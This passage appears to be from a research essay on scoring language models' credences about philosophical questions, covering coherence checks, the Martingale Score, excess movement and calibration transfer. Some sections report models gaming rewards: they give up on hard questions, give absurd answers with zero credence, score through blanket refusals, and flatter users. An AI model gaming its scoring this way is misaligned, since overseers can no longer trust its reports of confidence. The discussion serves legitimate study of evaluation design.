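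A reporter can also use a fixed formula that treats every basic claim as an independent coin toss. Each claim gets 0.5, "A and B" gets 0.25, "A or B" gets 0.75, and A given B gets 0.5. These credences pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks as long as the basic claims are logically independent. The reporter needs to understand only the words "and", "or" and "not". Checks that depend on the meaning of the claims, such as whether a theory implies a particular verdict, are harder to pass this way, though a reporter who is certain of a complete theory can still pass them.

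Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no measurable incoherence before any special training, but that it was also close to certain of nearly everything. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) measured consistency by asking models to defend opposite sides of public controversies, such as whether sweatshops do more harm than good. A model gets full marks for a pair of requests if it refuses both. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 69 out of 100, and about 15 of those points came from refusing both sides. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also score highly while favouring values that many people consider undesirable.

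Scorers can make the easy strategies less effective. Oesterheld divides his measure of inconsistency by how much a model's ratings vary overall, so giving every argument nearly the same rating doesn't help. He notes that this correction rewards models for using extreme ratings.

A harder problem arises when a reporter's credences conflict and one of them is much better than the other. Suppose a reporter has a credence of 0.8 in a moral theory which implies that it is right to push the man off the footbridge to save five people. The same reporter has a credence of only 0.05 that pushing him is right. If the theory is true then pushing is right, so the second credence should be at least as high as the first. There are several ways to fix this:

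| | Theory | Pushing is right | Total loss if both are false | Total loss if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Give up the theory | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.81 |
| Give up the verdict | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The last three rows all get a perfect coherence score. If the theory is false and pushing is wrong, a reporter who raises the second credence to 0.8 becomes coherent by abandoning the better of their two judgments, and doubles their total loss. Moving to the nearest coherent set is safer, since it lowers the total loss in every possible case. But it is a compromise between the two judgments, and it leaves the second credence at 0.425 even though the reporter was right to think pushing was wrong.

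### Fitting theories to considered judgments

Philosophers have a method for resolving such conflicts, called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in 1955, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in 1971. Rawls started from *considered judgments*, the ones people make calmly, with confidence, and without standing to gain from the answer.

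This suggests a reply to the charge that coherence is empty. Consistency doesn't make a fairy tale more credible, because nobody had a reason to believe any part of it. But on this view, considered judgments have some credibility of their own, and a theory that fits many of them is more credible as a result. As with philosophers' votes, agreement between independent judgments supports a claim only if each judgment is more likely than not to be right.

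A scorer could fix credences in some considered judgments and penalize a model for the distance between its credences and the nearest coherent set that keeps the fixed ones. If the credence that pushing is right stays at 0.05, the reporter has to lower their credence in the theory to 0.05 as well. A model could no longer score well by giving 0.5 to everything or by adopting an arbitrary theory.

The objection is that we may have no good reason to trust the judgments we started with. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making our moral beliefs fit together gives us no reason to accept them unless some were credible to begin with. In 2005 Peter Singer argued more specifically that our reluctance to push a man off a footbridge to save five others is an emotional reaction that evolved in response to violence at close quarters, and that we should discount it. If Singer is right,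 the scorer has fixed the wrong credence, and the penalty steers models away from a theory that might be true.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that everyone has to start from some judgment. Singer, too, relies on the judgment that it makes no moral difference whether we kill someone with our hands or with a switch. They add that any considered judgment can be revised, and that learning where a judgment came from can be a good reason to drop it. That is a sensible policy for a person thinking about ethics, but it doesn't give a scorer a fixed target. If every judgment is open to revision, a model again gets a perfect score whether it gives both claims 0.05 or both 0.8. If the scorer instead fixes the judgment about the footbridge, models learn to agree with the scorer about it.

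## Scoring stability under new arguments

Coherence checks compare credences that a reporter holds at one time. A scorer can also give the reporter new arguments and see how its credences change. If a reporter gives compatibilism a credence of 0.8 and drops to 0.5 after reading one standard objection, it probably hadn't thought about the question carefully. Penalizing such drops would not require an answer key. But "stability" can mean several things, and most of them aren't worth rewarding.

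### What stability could mean

*Resilience* is how much a credence resists change when new information arrives. Skyrms (1977) used the idea to analyse claims about chance in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*. Suppose you have tossed one coin ten thousand times and half the tosses landed heads, while you know nothing about the bias of a second coin. Your credence that the next toss lands heads should be 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads, your credence in heads on the following toss should stay at about 0.5 for the first coin but rise to 2/3 for the second, if you began by treating every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely. Joyce (2005) connected resilience with the amount of evidence behind a credence. A student who has taken one seminar on free will and a professor who has taught it for twenty years might both have a credence of 0.7 in compatibilism,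 but the professor's credence should be harder to shift.

In a more ambitious sense, a credence is stable if the reporter would still hold it after considering every relevant argument for as long as they liked.

A reporter has the *martingale property* if the expected value of their later credence equals their present credence. The property concerns only the direction of change, so a reporter can have it even when their credence is certain to change. With the second coin, your credence will move from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, each with probability one half, so its expected value is still 1/2.

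Of these, only the martingale property follows from Bayesian rationality, which requires coherent credences that change by *conditioning*. Someone who conditions on evidence adopts the credence they previously had in a claim given that evidence. A Bayesian with little evidence should have credences that move a lot. A rational credence also doesn't have to survive full reflection. Suppose full reflection would settle whether utilitarianism is true. A reporter with a credence of 0.7 then expects to end at 1 with probability 0.7 and at 0 with probability 0.3. They know that 0.7 won't survive, but it is the right credence for now because it is the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by probability.

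### Why a predictable change is a mistake

A reporter's credence should equal the average of the credences they might have after reading new arguments, weighted by their probability. Paleka and colleagues used this expected-evidence check on forecasters. A reporter who has a credence of 0.8 in compatibilism but expects to average 0.7 after reading its critics fails the check, and should already be at 0.7.

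Reading the critics can still change someone's mind. If their credence is 0.7, they might think there is a 40 percent chance that the objection is strong, which would lower their credence to 0.4, and a 60 percent chance that it is weak, which would raise it to 0.9. The average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.7, their current credence. It is easy to forget that the objection might be weak, and that finding only weak objections after looking for a strong one is evidence for the view.

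A reporter who ignores this can lose money. If their credence in compatibilism is 0.8 today and certain to be 0.7 tomorrow, they will pay $0.80 today for a ticket worth $1 if compatibilism is true, and sell it back tomorrow for $0.70.

### When to distrust a later credence

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*, which says that your credence in a claim, supposing that your later credence in it will be r, should be r. If you follow the principle, your present credence equals your expected later credence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible.

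*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to the Reflection principle. In one, a drug makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take it tonight is no reason to think you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti now, but will later remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You shouldn't lower your current credence that you are eating spaghetti to 0.1.

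In one of the cases closer to philosophy, Persi is a magician so eloquent that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90 percent sure that he knows how it landed, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he says heads, you will become certain of heads. But your present credence in heads, given that he says heads, should be 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that he knows plus half of the 0.1 chance that he is guessing. Briggs's amended principle gets this figure by subtracting the error you expect in your later credence, here 0.05, from that later credence.

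In another case, an agnostic considers a PhD at a university where all the professors think that belief is a matter of choice, and expects to believe in God by the end of it. Briggs thinks that whether the agnostic should already move towards belief depends on whether they regard the course as an education or as a bad influence. In a third case, a scientist at a small university seems to have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs accepts that this scientist should already be less confident. Likewise, a philosopher whose last ten arguments for compatibilism all failed when first presented at a conference would have reason to be less confident in the next one.

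Briggs concludes that you must follow the original principle only if you are certain that you will condition on true evidence. If you violate it because you lack that certainty, you are still exposed to a sure loss, but Briggs argues that this reveals doubt about your own future reasoning rather than incoherence. A scorer who penalizes every predictable change therefore assumes that the reporter has no good reason for such doubt. That assumption is risky for a model that will read persuasive text in the meantime.

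### Learning an argument instead of a fact

The expected-evidence check assumes the reporter learns a fact. But many philosophical arguments only show that premises the reader already accepts have a surprising consequence, without adding new facts. A perfect Bayesian has already taken every logical consequence into account, so such an argument would not change their credences.

Something like the martingale property can still hold for reasoners who have to work out the consequences of their beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it for their imaginary market in sentences of arithmetic. In the long run, the reasoner's credence in a sentence matches the credence it expects to have later, when more proofs have arrived. So a reasoner can in principle learn by thinking alone without changing its mind in a predictable direction. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and it relies on a steady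 supply of proofs, which philosophy lacks.

People can also meet arguments they had never conceived of. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides to do something by himself, unaware that someone else was ready to make him do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers concluded that the man is responsible for his act although he couldn't have done otherwise, which supports compatibilism. Nobody in 1960 had a credence about how they would react to this example. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models people who learn things they had never conceived of, and examines whether their changes of credence could have come from conditioning in a richer set of possibilities. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) discusses a similar account, on which any coherent change of belief is conditioning in a bigger space of possibilities.

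A philosopher in 1960 could still have had an opinion about unforeseen arguments in general. If their credences in traditional views had usually fallen when they read something new, they had a reason to lower those credences in advance. This suggests a test that a scorer can run over many questions. If a reporter gives a set of claims a credence of x today, the reporter's later credences in those claims, after more argument, should average x. This is the calibration test with the reporter's later credence in place of the truth.

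### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement for language models. They record a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning, for many questions, and fit the straight line

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant.

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*, which should be zero if the direction of change is unpredictable. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. If it is negative, credences tend to move back towards the middle.

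The paper tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third kind, the models read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept it. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The prompts told them to consider that they might be wrong, told them to argue only for what they already believed, or gave neither instruction.

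The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 settings for step-by-step reasoning (six models, three tasks and three sets of instructions). The last column below illustrates the size of the effect if credences move away from 0.5 at the average rate for five steps.

| Questions | Average slope per step | Where a credence of 0.8 would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.86 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.99 |
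| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.95 |

The paper-review average uses the absolute values of the slopes. All three negative slopes were in that task, and keeping their signs lowers the average to 0.057 and the last figure to 0.90. Oddly, all three came from models told to argue only for their existing belief.

Asking models to be critical of their opinions barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. Debate worked better on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. On paper review, however, every debate slope was positive, with an average of 0.14.

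GPT-4o, rather than the models being tested, supplied the credences in this experiment by reading each model's reasoning and giving a probability after every step. Two human raters who did the same on small samples agreed with it fairly well, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But GPT-4o was told to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the score measures how the reasoning moves a reader. A model that keeps listing considerations for its first answer will look entrenched, even if its own confidence never changed.

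### Does a zero slope go with accuracy?

On forecasting questions, settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. With a slope of zero, the typical score was slightly better than 0.25, the score from always answering 0.5. With a slope of 0.04, it was slightly worse than 0.25. This link was therefore found among forecasters that were at best barely better than guessing.

He et al. found no such link for paper review. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard, citing an experiment in which two committees judged the same papers and their decisions had a correlation of 0.58. They may be right, but the score still has support only on forecasting questions, and models that reasoned step by step were more entrenched on ChangeMyView, where there are no recorded answers to check against.

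There is also reason to expect the link to fail in some cases. Suppose a model gives hasty first answers of 0.6 and 0.4, then thinks and moves to 0.9 and 0.1, and that 90 percent of the claims in the higher group are true and 10 percent of those in the lower group. Thinking has halved the average Brier loss, from 0.18 to 0.09. Yet the change is perfectly predictable from the first answer, and the slope is 3, far higher than anything in the experiment. The error was that the first answers were much too cautious. A nonzero slope shows that the earlier and later credences are inconsistent, but not which of them to distrust.

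Measurement error can produce a slope by itself. If a judge happens to rate a model's first credence too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and the model will appear to have moved back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the size of this effect. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope is

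−(variance of the error) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the error).

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the true credences and 0.1 for the measurement error, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. To correct for this, Akke and colleagues compare each change with the credence measured one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change. In a simulation of an ideal reasoner, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. If the errors in the Martingale Score experiment were also independent from step to step, they would have made entrenchment look weaker than it was.

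With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem in five models that chose laboratory experiments in searches for better proteins, catalysts and the like. The models received the results after each round, and all five overreacted to them, especially in the first round. One difference is that these models received new results from outside, while the models in the Martingale Score study mostly reacted to their own reasoning.

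But outside information doesn't always cause overreaction. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when they learn of exceptions to general rules. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, it found significant confirmation bias, meaning too little response to information that conflicts with an earlier belief. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If models do the same with arguments, a single slope could be near zero because the two errors cancel.

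### How much a credence should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a test that reflects how often a reporter changes their mind, which the slope does not measure. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

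The proof takes one line. Let p be the present credence and q the later one, and write E for the expected value. Since E[q] = p,

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

For example, the reporter who was about to read the critics of compatibilism starts with a credence of 0.7. Their credence will end at 0.9 with probability 0.6 or at 0.4 with probability 0.4.

| | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
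|---|---|---|---|
| Weak objection, credence 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Strong objection, credence 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Their uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.15. This reduction of 0.06 equals the average movement. A strong objection leaves them more uncertain than they began, which is fine as long as it doesn't happen too often.

*Excess movement* is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. A large excess means someone keeps changing their mind without becoming much more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measured it in the forecasts of over three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 percent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others.

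The test doesn't require a question to resolve or the scorer to know anything about it, so we can apply it to a philosopher whose credence in free will swings between 0.3 and 0.7 with every article they read. Each swing adds 0.16 to their movement and leaves their uncertainty at 0.21, so after ten swings their movement totals 1.6. A Bayesian's expected movement can't exceed their initial uncertainty, so the chance of a Bayesian moving at least this much is no higher than 0.21/1.6, or about 13 percent, which gives us reason to suspect that the philosopher isn't updating as a Bayesian would.

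The test cannot detect predictable changes from 0.5, because any change from 0.5 raises movement by exactly as much as it lowers uncertainty. A model that starts every question at 0.5 and always moves to 0.75 passes, even though its changes are completely predictable.

### Passing the tests without insight

A reporter who never changes their credences passes both tests, because their slope, movement and reduction in uncertainty are all zero. To compare this with other strategies, suppose each reporter starts with calibrated credences of 0.7 in half of a large set of claims and 0.3 in the rest. The last column shows each reporter's average Brier loss after a round of argument.

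| Reporter | Credences that began at 0.7 | Slope | Excess movement | Later Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 0.9 or 0.4, as above | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never moves | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Spins a wheel | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Becomes entrenched | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Changes sides | 0.3 | −2 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

(Credences that began at 0.3 mirror these, and the careful reader's later credences are also calibrated.)

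The third reporter spins a wheel that lands on "true" 70 percent of the time and becomes certain of whatever comes up. This doubles their loss. But their credence still averages 0.7, and the certainty they gain exactly matches their movement, so they pass both tests. The entrenched reporter fails both, despite losing only 0.01 more than if they had kept their original credence. A developer who trained a model on either test would therefore reward spinning the wheel over mild stubbornness.

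Persuasive but bad arguments work much like the wheel. Before Persi speaks, your credence in heads is 0.5, and afterwards it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.25. Both would still be 0.25 if he knew nothing about the coin and were wrong half the time. A model that becomes certain of whichever side has the more eloquent advocate can pass in the same way, provided each side wins as often as the model's starting credences predict.

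### Choosing and ordering the arguments

The scorer also has to decide which arguments the reporter reads. Suppose a critic of compatibilism can produce an impressive objection 90 percent of the time if compatibilism is false, but also 60 percent of the time if it is true, because clever people can make a case for most things. A reporter at 0.7 who sees such an objection should fall only to

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.61.

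If the critic tries and fails to produce an objection, the reporter's credence should rise to 0.90. If the critic does produce one, a reporter who forgets that critics are paid to criticize, and treats the objection as a chance discovery, will lower their credence far too much. Their credence will then move predictably with the slant of the reading list. Balancing the list with equal numbers of arguments for and against every view would not be fair, since it would include as many arguments for the five-minute universe as against it.

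A simpler test is to vary the order of the arguments. If two copies of a model read the same ten arguments in different orders, and the order carries no information, they should finish with the same credence. A scorer could shuffle the arguments and penalize any difference in the final credence. Order affected philosophers' own verdicts on the trolley problem in a similar test. The penalty would catch a model that always sides with the last argument it read, but a model that ignores every argument would again get a perfect score.

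Yielding to pressure is also a predictable change. Suppose a model drops from 0.8 to 0.5, or rises from 0.2 to 0.5, whenever a user objects without giving a reason. The slope is −1 and the excess movement is 0.18, so both tests detect it as long as the scorer includes such objections. But the model would score equally well whether it fixed this by holding its position unless it hears a reason or by starting at 0.5, where yielding wouldn't change its credence.

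The Martingale Score isn't much use for detecting whether a model gives in to pressure unless someone applies that pressure. He et al. tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering its users. It scored 0.070 on ChangeMyView questions, and the version tested a week later scored 0.067, although the prompts weren't quite the same.

### Scoring a credence against the reporter's later one

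The tests so far check for patterns across many questions. A scorer could instead let a model argue with itself or others for a long time and use its final credence as the substitute target. As with any substitute, the best report is the value the reporter expects the target to have. For a reporter with the martingale property, that value is their current credence, so the best report is an honest one, which wasn't the case when the target was a survey. The reporter at 0.7 who expects to end at 0.9 or 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.06 for reporting 0.7, and 0.07 for reporting 0.59 to match the survey of philosophers.

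This method has a weakness because the reporter helps to produce the later credence it is scored against. The honest reader's expected loss of 0.06 comes entirely from the chance of learning something, so a reporter can avoid any loss by refusing to learn. The obvious remedy is to take the later credence from a separate copy of the model that gets no reward for agreeing with the first. The first copy is then forecasting the result of a long argument, which seems like a useful skill if long arguments lead to the truth.

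Training of this kind worked for TD-Gammon, a program Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimated chance of winning from the previous position towards its estimate for the new one. It became nearly as good as the best human players. But every game ended in a win or a loss, and the program adjusted its final estimate towards that result. Without the results, a program that gave every position a 50 percent chance of winning would have had no errors to correct. Similarly, a model that ends every discussion of free will with a credence of 0.5, after fairly summarizing both sides, could learn to start at 0.5 and predict its final credence perfectly.

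Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained language models in almost exactly this way. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Its probabilities for the options drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They then trained the model's early probabilities to match its later ones, using a version of the logarithmic score. Each training step treated the later probabilities as fixed, so training did not directly push them towards the early ones.

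The drift fell sharply, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B stayed within about a point of what it was when Kim and colleagues simply asked the untrained model each question. Brier scores improved on all three tests of general knowledge and reasoning when the prompt included five sample answers from the model, but got worse on two of the three when it included only one. Kim and colleagues say that the method stabilizes a model's beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness". It also involves no new arguments, since the model sees only its own repeated answers. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to anticipate its later credences, but not that its credences after a long argument about free will would be worth anticipating.

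He et al. list training on the Martingale Score as future work. Two other projects from 2026 use related ideas in training, but both require known correct answers. *BRIAR* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into segments and, after each one, estimates the chance that the model will reach the correct answer, which requires a checker to mark final answers right or wrong. Those chances have the martingale property, and their expected total movement is p(1 − p), as in Augenblick and Rabin's result for questions that resolve. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains models to resist misleading hints. When the hint is wrong, the model gets a bonus for the correct answer and a penalty for following the hint. It gets no such bonus when the hint is right, since that might teach it to follow every hint. To apply this method to an argument about free will, a developer would first have to know whether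 the argument was misleading.

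## Carrying over calibration from questions that do resolve

A scorer could also leave credences about free will unscored. Developers would train a model on questions that have recorded answers, and trust it to stay well calibrated on the rest. People reason this way when they trust a doctor about a rare illness because she has a good record with common ones. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Training with a proper scoring rule makes a model well calibrated on questions with recorded answers.
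2. The model reasons about philosophical questions in the same way.
3. Reasoning that produces good credences where there are answers also produces good credences in philosophy.
4. So the model's credences in philosophical claims will be good.

Under this approach, a model's answers about free will don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to copy a survey or to think carefully about the question. The approach therefore works only if good habits carry over from questions that do resolve.

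### Choosing the best reasoner

The most ambitious version is a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog describes. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. The systems would differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, simplicity and fitting the data, and in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. Developers would test the systems in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to those that did best. They could also combine the answers of several of these systems to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

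Checkable questions might not test the rules that matter in philosophy. Suppose developers build eight systems by varying three rules, each with two settings: how much to value simplicity, how fast to respond to new evidence, and whether to trust moral intuitions about cases over moral principles. Forecasts and proofs can show which settings of the first two rules work best, but the moral rule makes no difference to any forecast or proof. Two systems therefore tie for first place, and no number of extra forecasts will break the tie, even though the two give opposite answers when asked whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others.

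Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen. The right moral view might depend on starting with the right intuitions, and then better reasoning would only make a system's mistakes more consistent. But Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans were in a similar position. Evolution never selected for getting Newcomb's problem right. It selected for a general ability to reason because that helped our ancestors reproduce, and we then used that ability to learn some philosophy, such as that we shouldn't simply maximize average well-being. Intuitions that help a system across every checkable subject might also be reliable on questions that can't be checked, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't share human biases such as ignoring the scale of a problem.

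This is a good reason to think the proposal could work, but it doesn't show that a general faculty of reason is enough. Compatibilists and incompatibilists have the same faculty and do equally well at arithmetic. Evolution also gave us the reluctance to push the man, which Peter Singer thinks we should discount.

An outsider who is unsure whether the skill carries over should discount the winner's answers. Suppose the winning system gives compatibilism a credence of 0.9. The outsider has a credence of 0.6 that its credences are as good in philosophy as in forecasting, and thinks that otherwise they are worthless. Starting from even odds, the outsider should have a credence of

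0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Another thousand good forecasts would make the outsider surer that the system forecasts well, but might not raise the 0.6 at all.

### Training with a scoring rule, and how models game it

Superintelligent systems aren't available for this experiment, but researchers have trained ordinary language models with scoring rules and tested them on other subjects. Damani and colleagues have a model answer a question and state its credence q that the answer is correct. The reward is

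c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer matches the one on file and 0 if it doesn't. The first term pays for being right, and the second is the Brier loss. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual credence.

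The first term is essential because, under the Brier loss alone, a model can output "potato" as the capital of France, give this answer a credence of 0, and incur no loss. The next table compares this trick with an honest best answer.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier loss alone | Damani and colleagues' reward | Same, with the Brier loss doubled | Absurd answer, credence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
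| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

When the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5. The model should therefore try on easy questions and give up on hard ones.

Models do learn this. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which they had removed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 63 percent of the easy questions right and 21 percent of the hard ones. With the doubled Brier loss, these figures fell to 53 and 10 percent, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a credence of 0. With the Brier loss alone, its accuracy was close to zero. Damani and colleagues'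 reward caused almost no drop in accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards resist this kind of gaming. The reward has to be proper, and an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right rises. If the reward is c minus k times the Brier loss, k can't be more than 1. The logarithmic score fails if developers add it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, because a model would do better to give up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65 percent.

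A model that has learned to give up whenever it is probably wrong might also give up on most philosophical questions, even though nobody would train it on them, because they have several serious rival answers.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their model writes its answer first. They treat that answer as fixed during training and use the logarithmic score to reward only the credence, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. Its accuracy stays about the same.

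### How far calibration carries over

Both groups tested their models on subjects outside the training data. The figures below are calibration errors. To calculate one, the researchers sort answers into bins by stated credence and average the gap between the credence and the share of correct answers in each bin, so zero is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
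| Questions that combine facts from several paragraphs (Damani and colleagues) | The same kind | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| | Five other sets | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Trivia (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | Trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| | Medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| | Common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 |

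Some of the calibration carries over. Ordinary training for correctness made calibration on the six other sets slightly worse (0.46), so the improvement came from the scoring rule. Telling a model to reason about its uncertainty, without the scoring rule, helped much less.

But the errors outside the training subject are still large. On the six other sets, the model's average Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5. When Damani and colleagues sampled several rival answers to the same question, the model's credences in them added up to about 1 in the training subject but to more than 1 elsewhere. On the common-sense questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model was no better calibrated than before, although it became better at giving higher credences to right answers than to wrong ones.

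Calibration results in one subject are also a poor guide to which method will be well calibrated in another. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their model with a probe trained to estimate whether the model's answers were right. On trivia, both had calibration errors of about 0.02. On common-sense questions, the probe's error was 0.48, far worse than the untrained model's.

These tests are very different from philosophy, because they cover trivia, school mathematics, graduate science and medical exams, where every question has a known answer. The models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well transfer calibration better. But if the gain in calibration can disappear when moving from trivia to common sense questions, it could easily disappear when moving from trivia to questions about free will. Similarly, the Martingale Score was linked to accuracy for forecasts but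 not for paper reviews.

It is also unclear whether the model would carry over a habit of estimating how likely an answer is to be true or how likely it is to match the answer key. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and on trivia they are nearly the same. But a model with the second habit, when asked about compatibilism, might estimate what a philosophy examiner would accept. It would then report something close to the share of experts who accept compatibilism, even if it had never trained on a survey.

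### Settled questions that resemble philosophy

Developers could test a model on settled questions that are closer to philosophy, such as mathematical conjectures that have been proved or disproved. Like philosophical claims, conjectures couldn't have been otherwise, and mathematicians have credences in them long before anyone finds a proof. The evidence for a conjecture can be misleading. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every number n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

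Recent proofs are especially useful because a model can't have learned the result if its training data ended earlier. If an older model gave a conjecture a credence of 0.95 and someone has since proved it, the model's Brier loss is 0.0025. However, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical questions as an example of what it does not study. It calls a question *conceptual* if we have no access to the answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can make progress by debating arguments. Unlike mathematicians, who agree on what would count as a proof, philosophers often disagree about what would settle a question.

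Probability puzzles are more like philosophical questions, and some have fooled experts. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it and lets you switch. Switching wins two times out of three, which anyone can check with a simulation. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this in 1990, thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, wrote to say she was wrong.

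A simulation doesn't help with the Sleeping Beauty problem, because the best answer depends on how often the scorer scores it. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. In a thousand runs there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so the coin landed heads in about half of the runs but at only about a third of the wakings. Beauty's best report is therefore 1/3 if the scorer applies the Brier score at every waking, and 1/2 if the scorer applies it once per run. Since the puzzle is about which of these is right, the scorer has to assume an answer to it in order to choose between the two methods.

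According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, leading models in early 2026 agreed on 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and Bentham's Bulldog claims to know this is correct. But their agreement is weak evidence, since the models were trained on much of the same text.

### Decision problems with agreed answers

Decision theory has both settled and open questions about the same cases. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen, which in Newcomb's problem is taking one box. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that will cause the best results, which is taking both boxes. The 407 decision theory questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index come from DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld mostly wrote. They have correct answers because they cover things such as what a theory recommends in a given case. Epoch AI explains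 that another 130 questions ask for the model's own attitudes and have no correct answers. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the first group right, while the best models get nearly all of it right. Even a model that does this well still has to choose which theory to follow.

Under Shulman's proposal, we would look at which side the best models take. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on the checkable questions were also more likely to take one box. If good reasoning carries over, this is evidence for one-boxing, although 73 percent of decision theorists favour two boxes. But the better models may have learned more from online discussions in which one-boxing is popular. In a 2013 survey of users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one.

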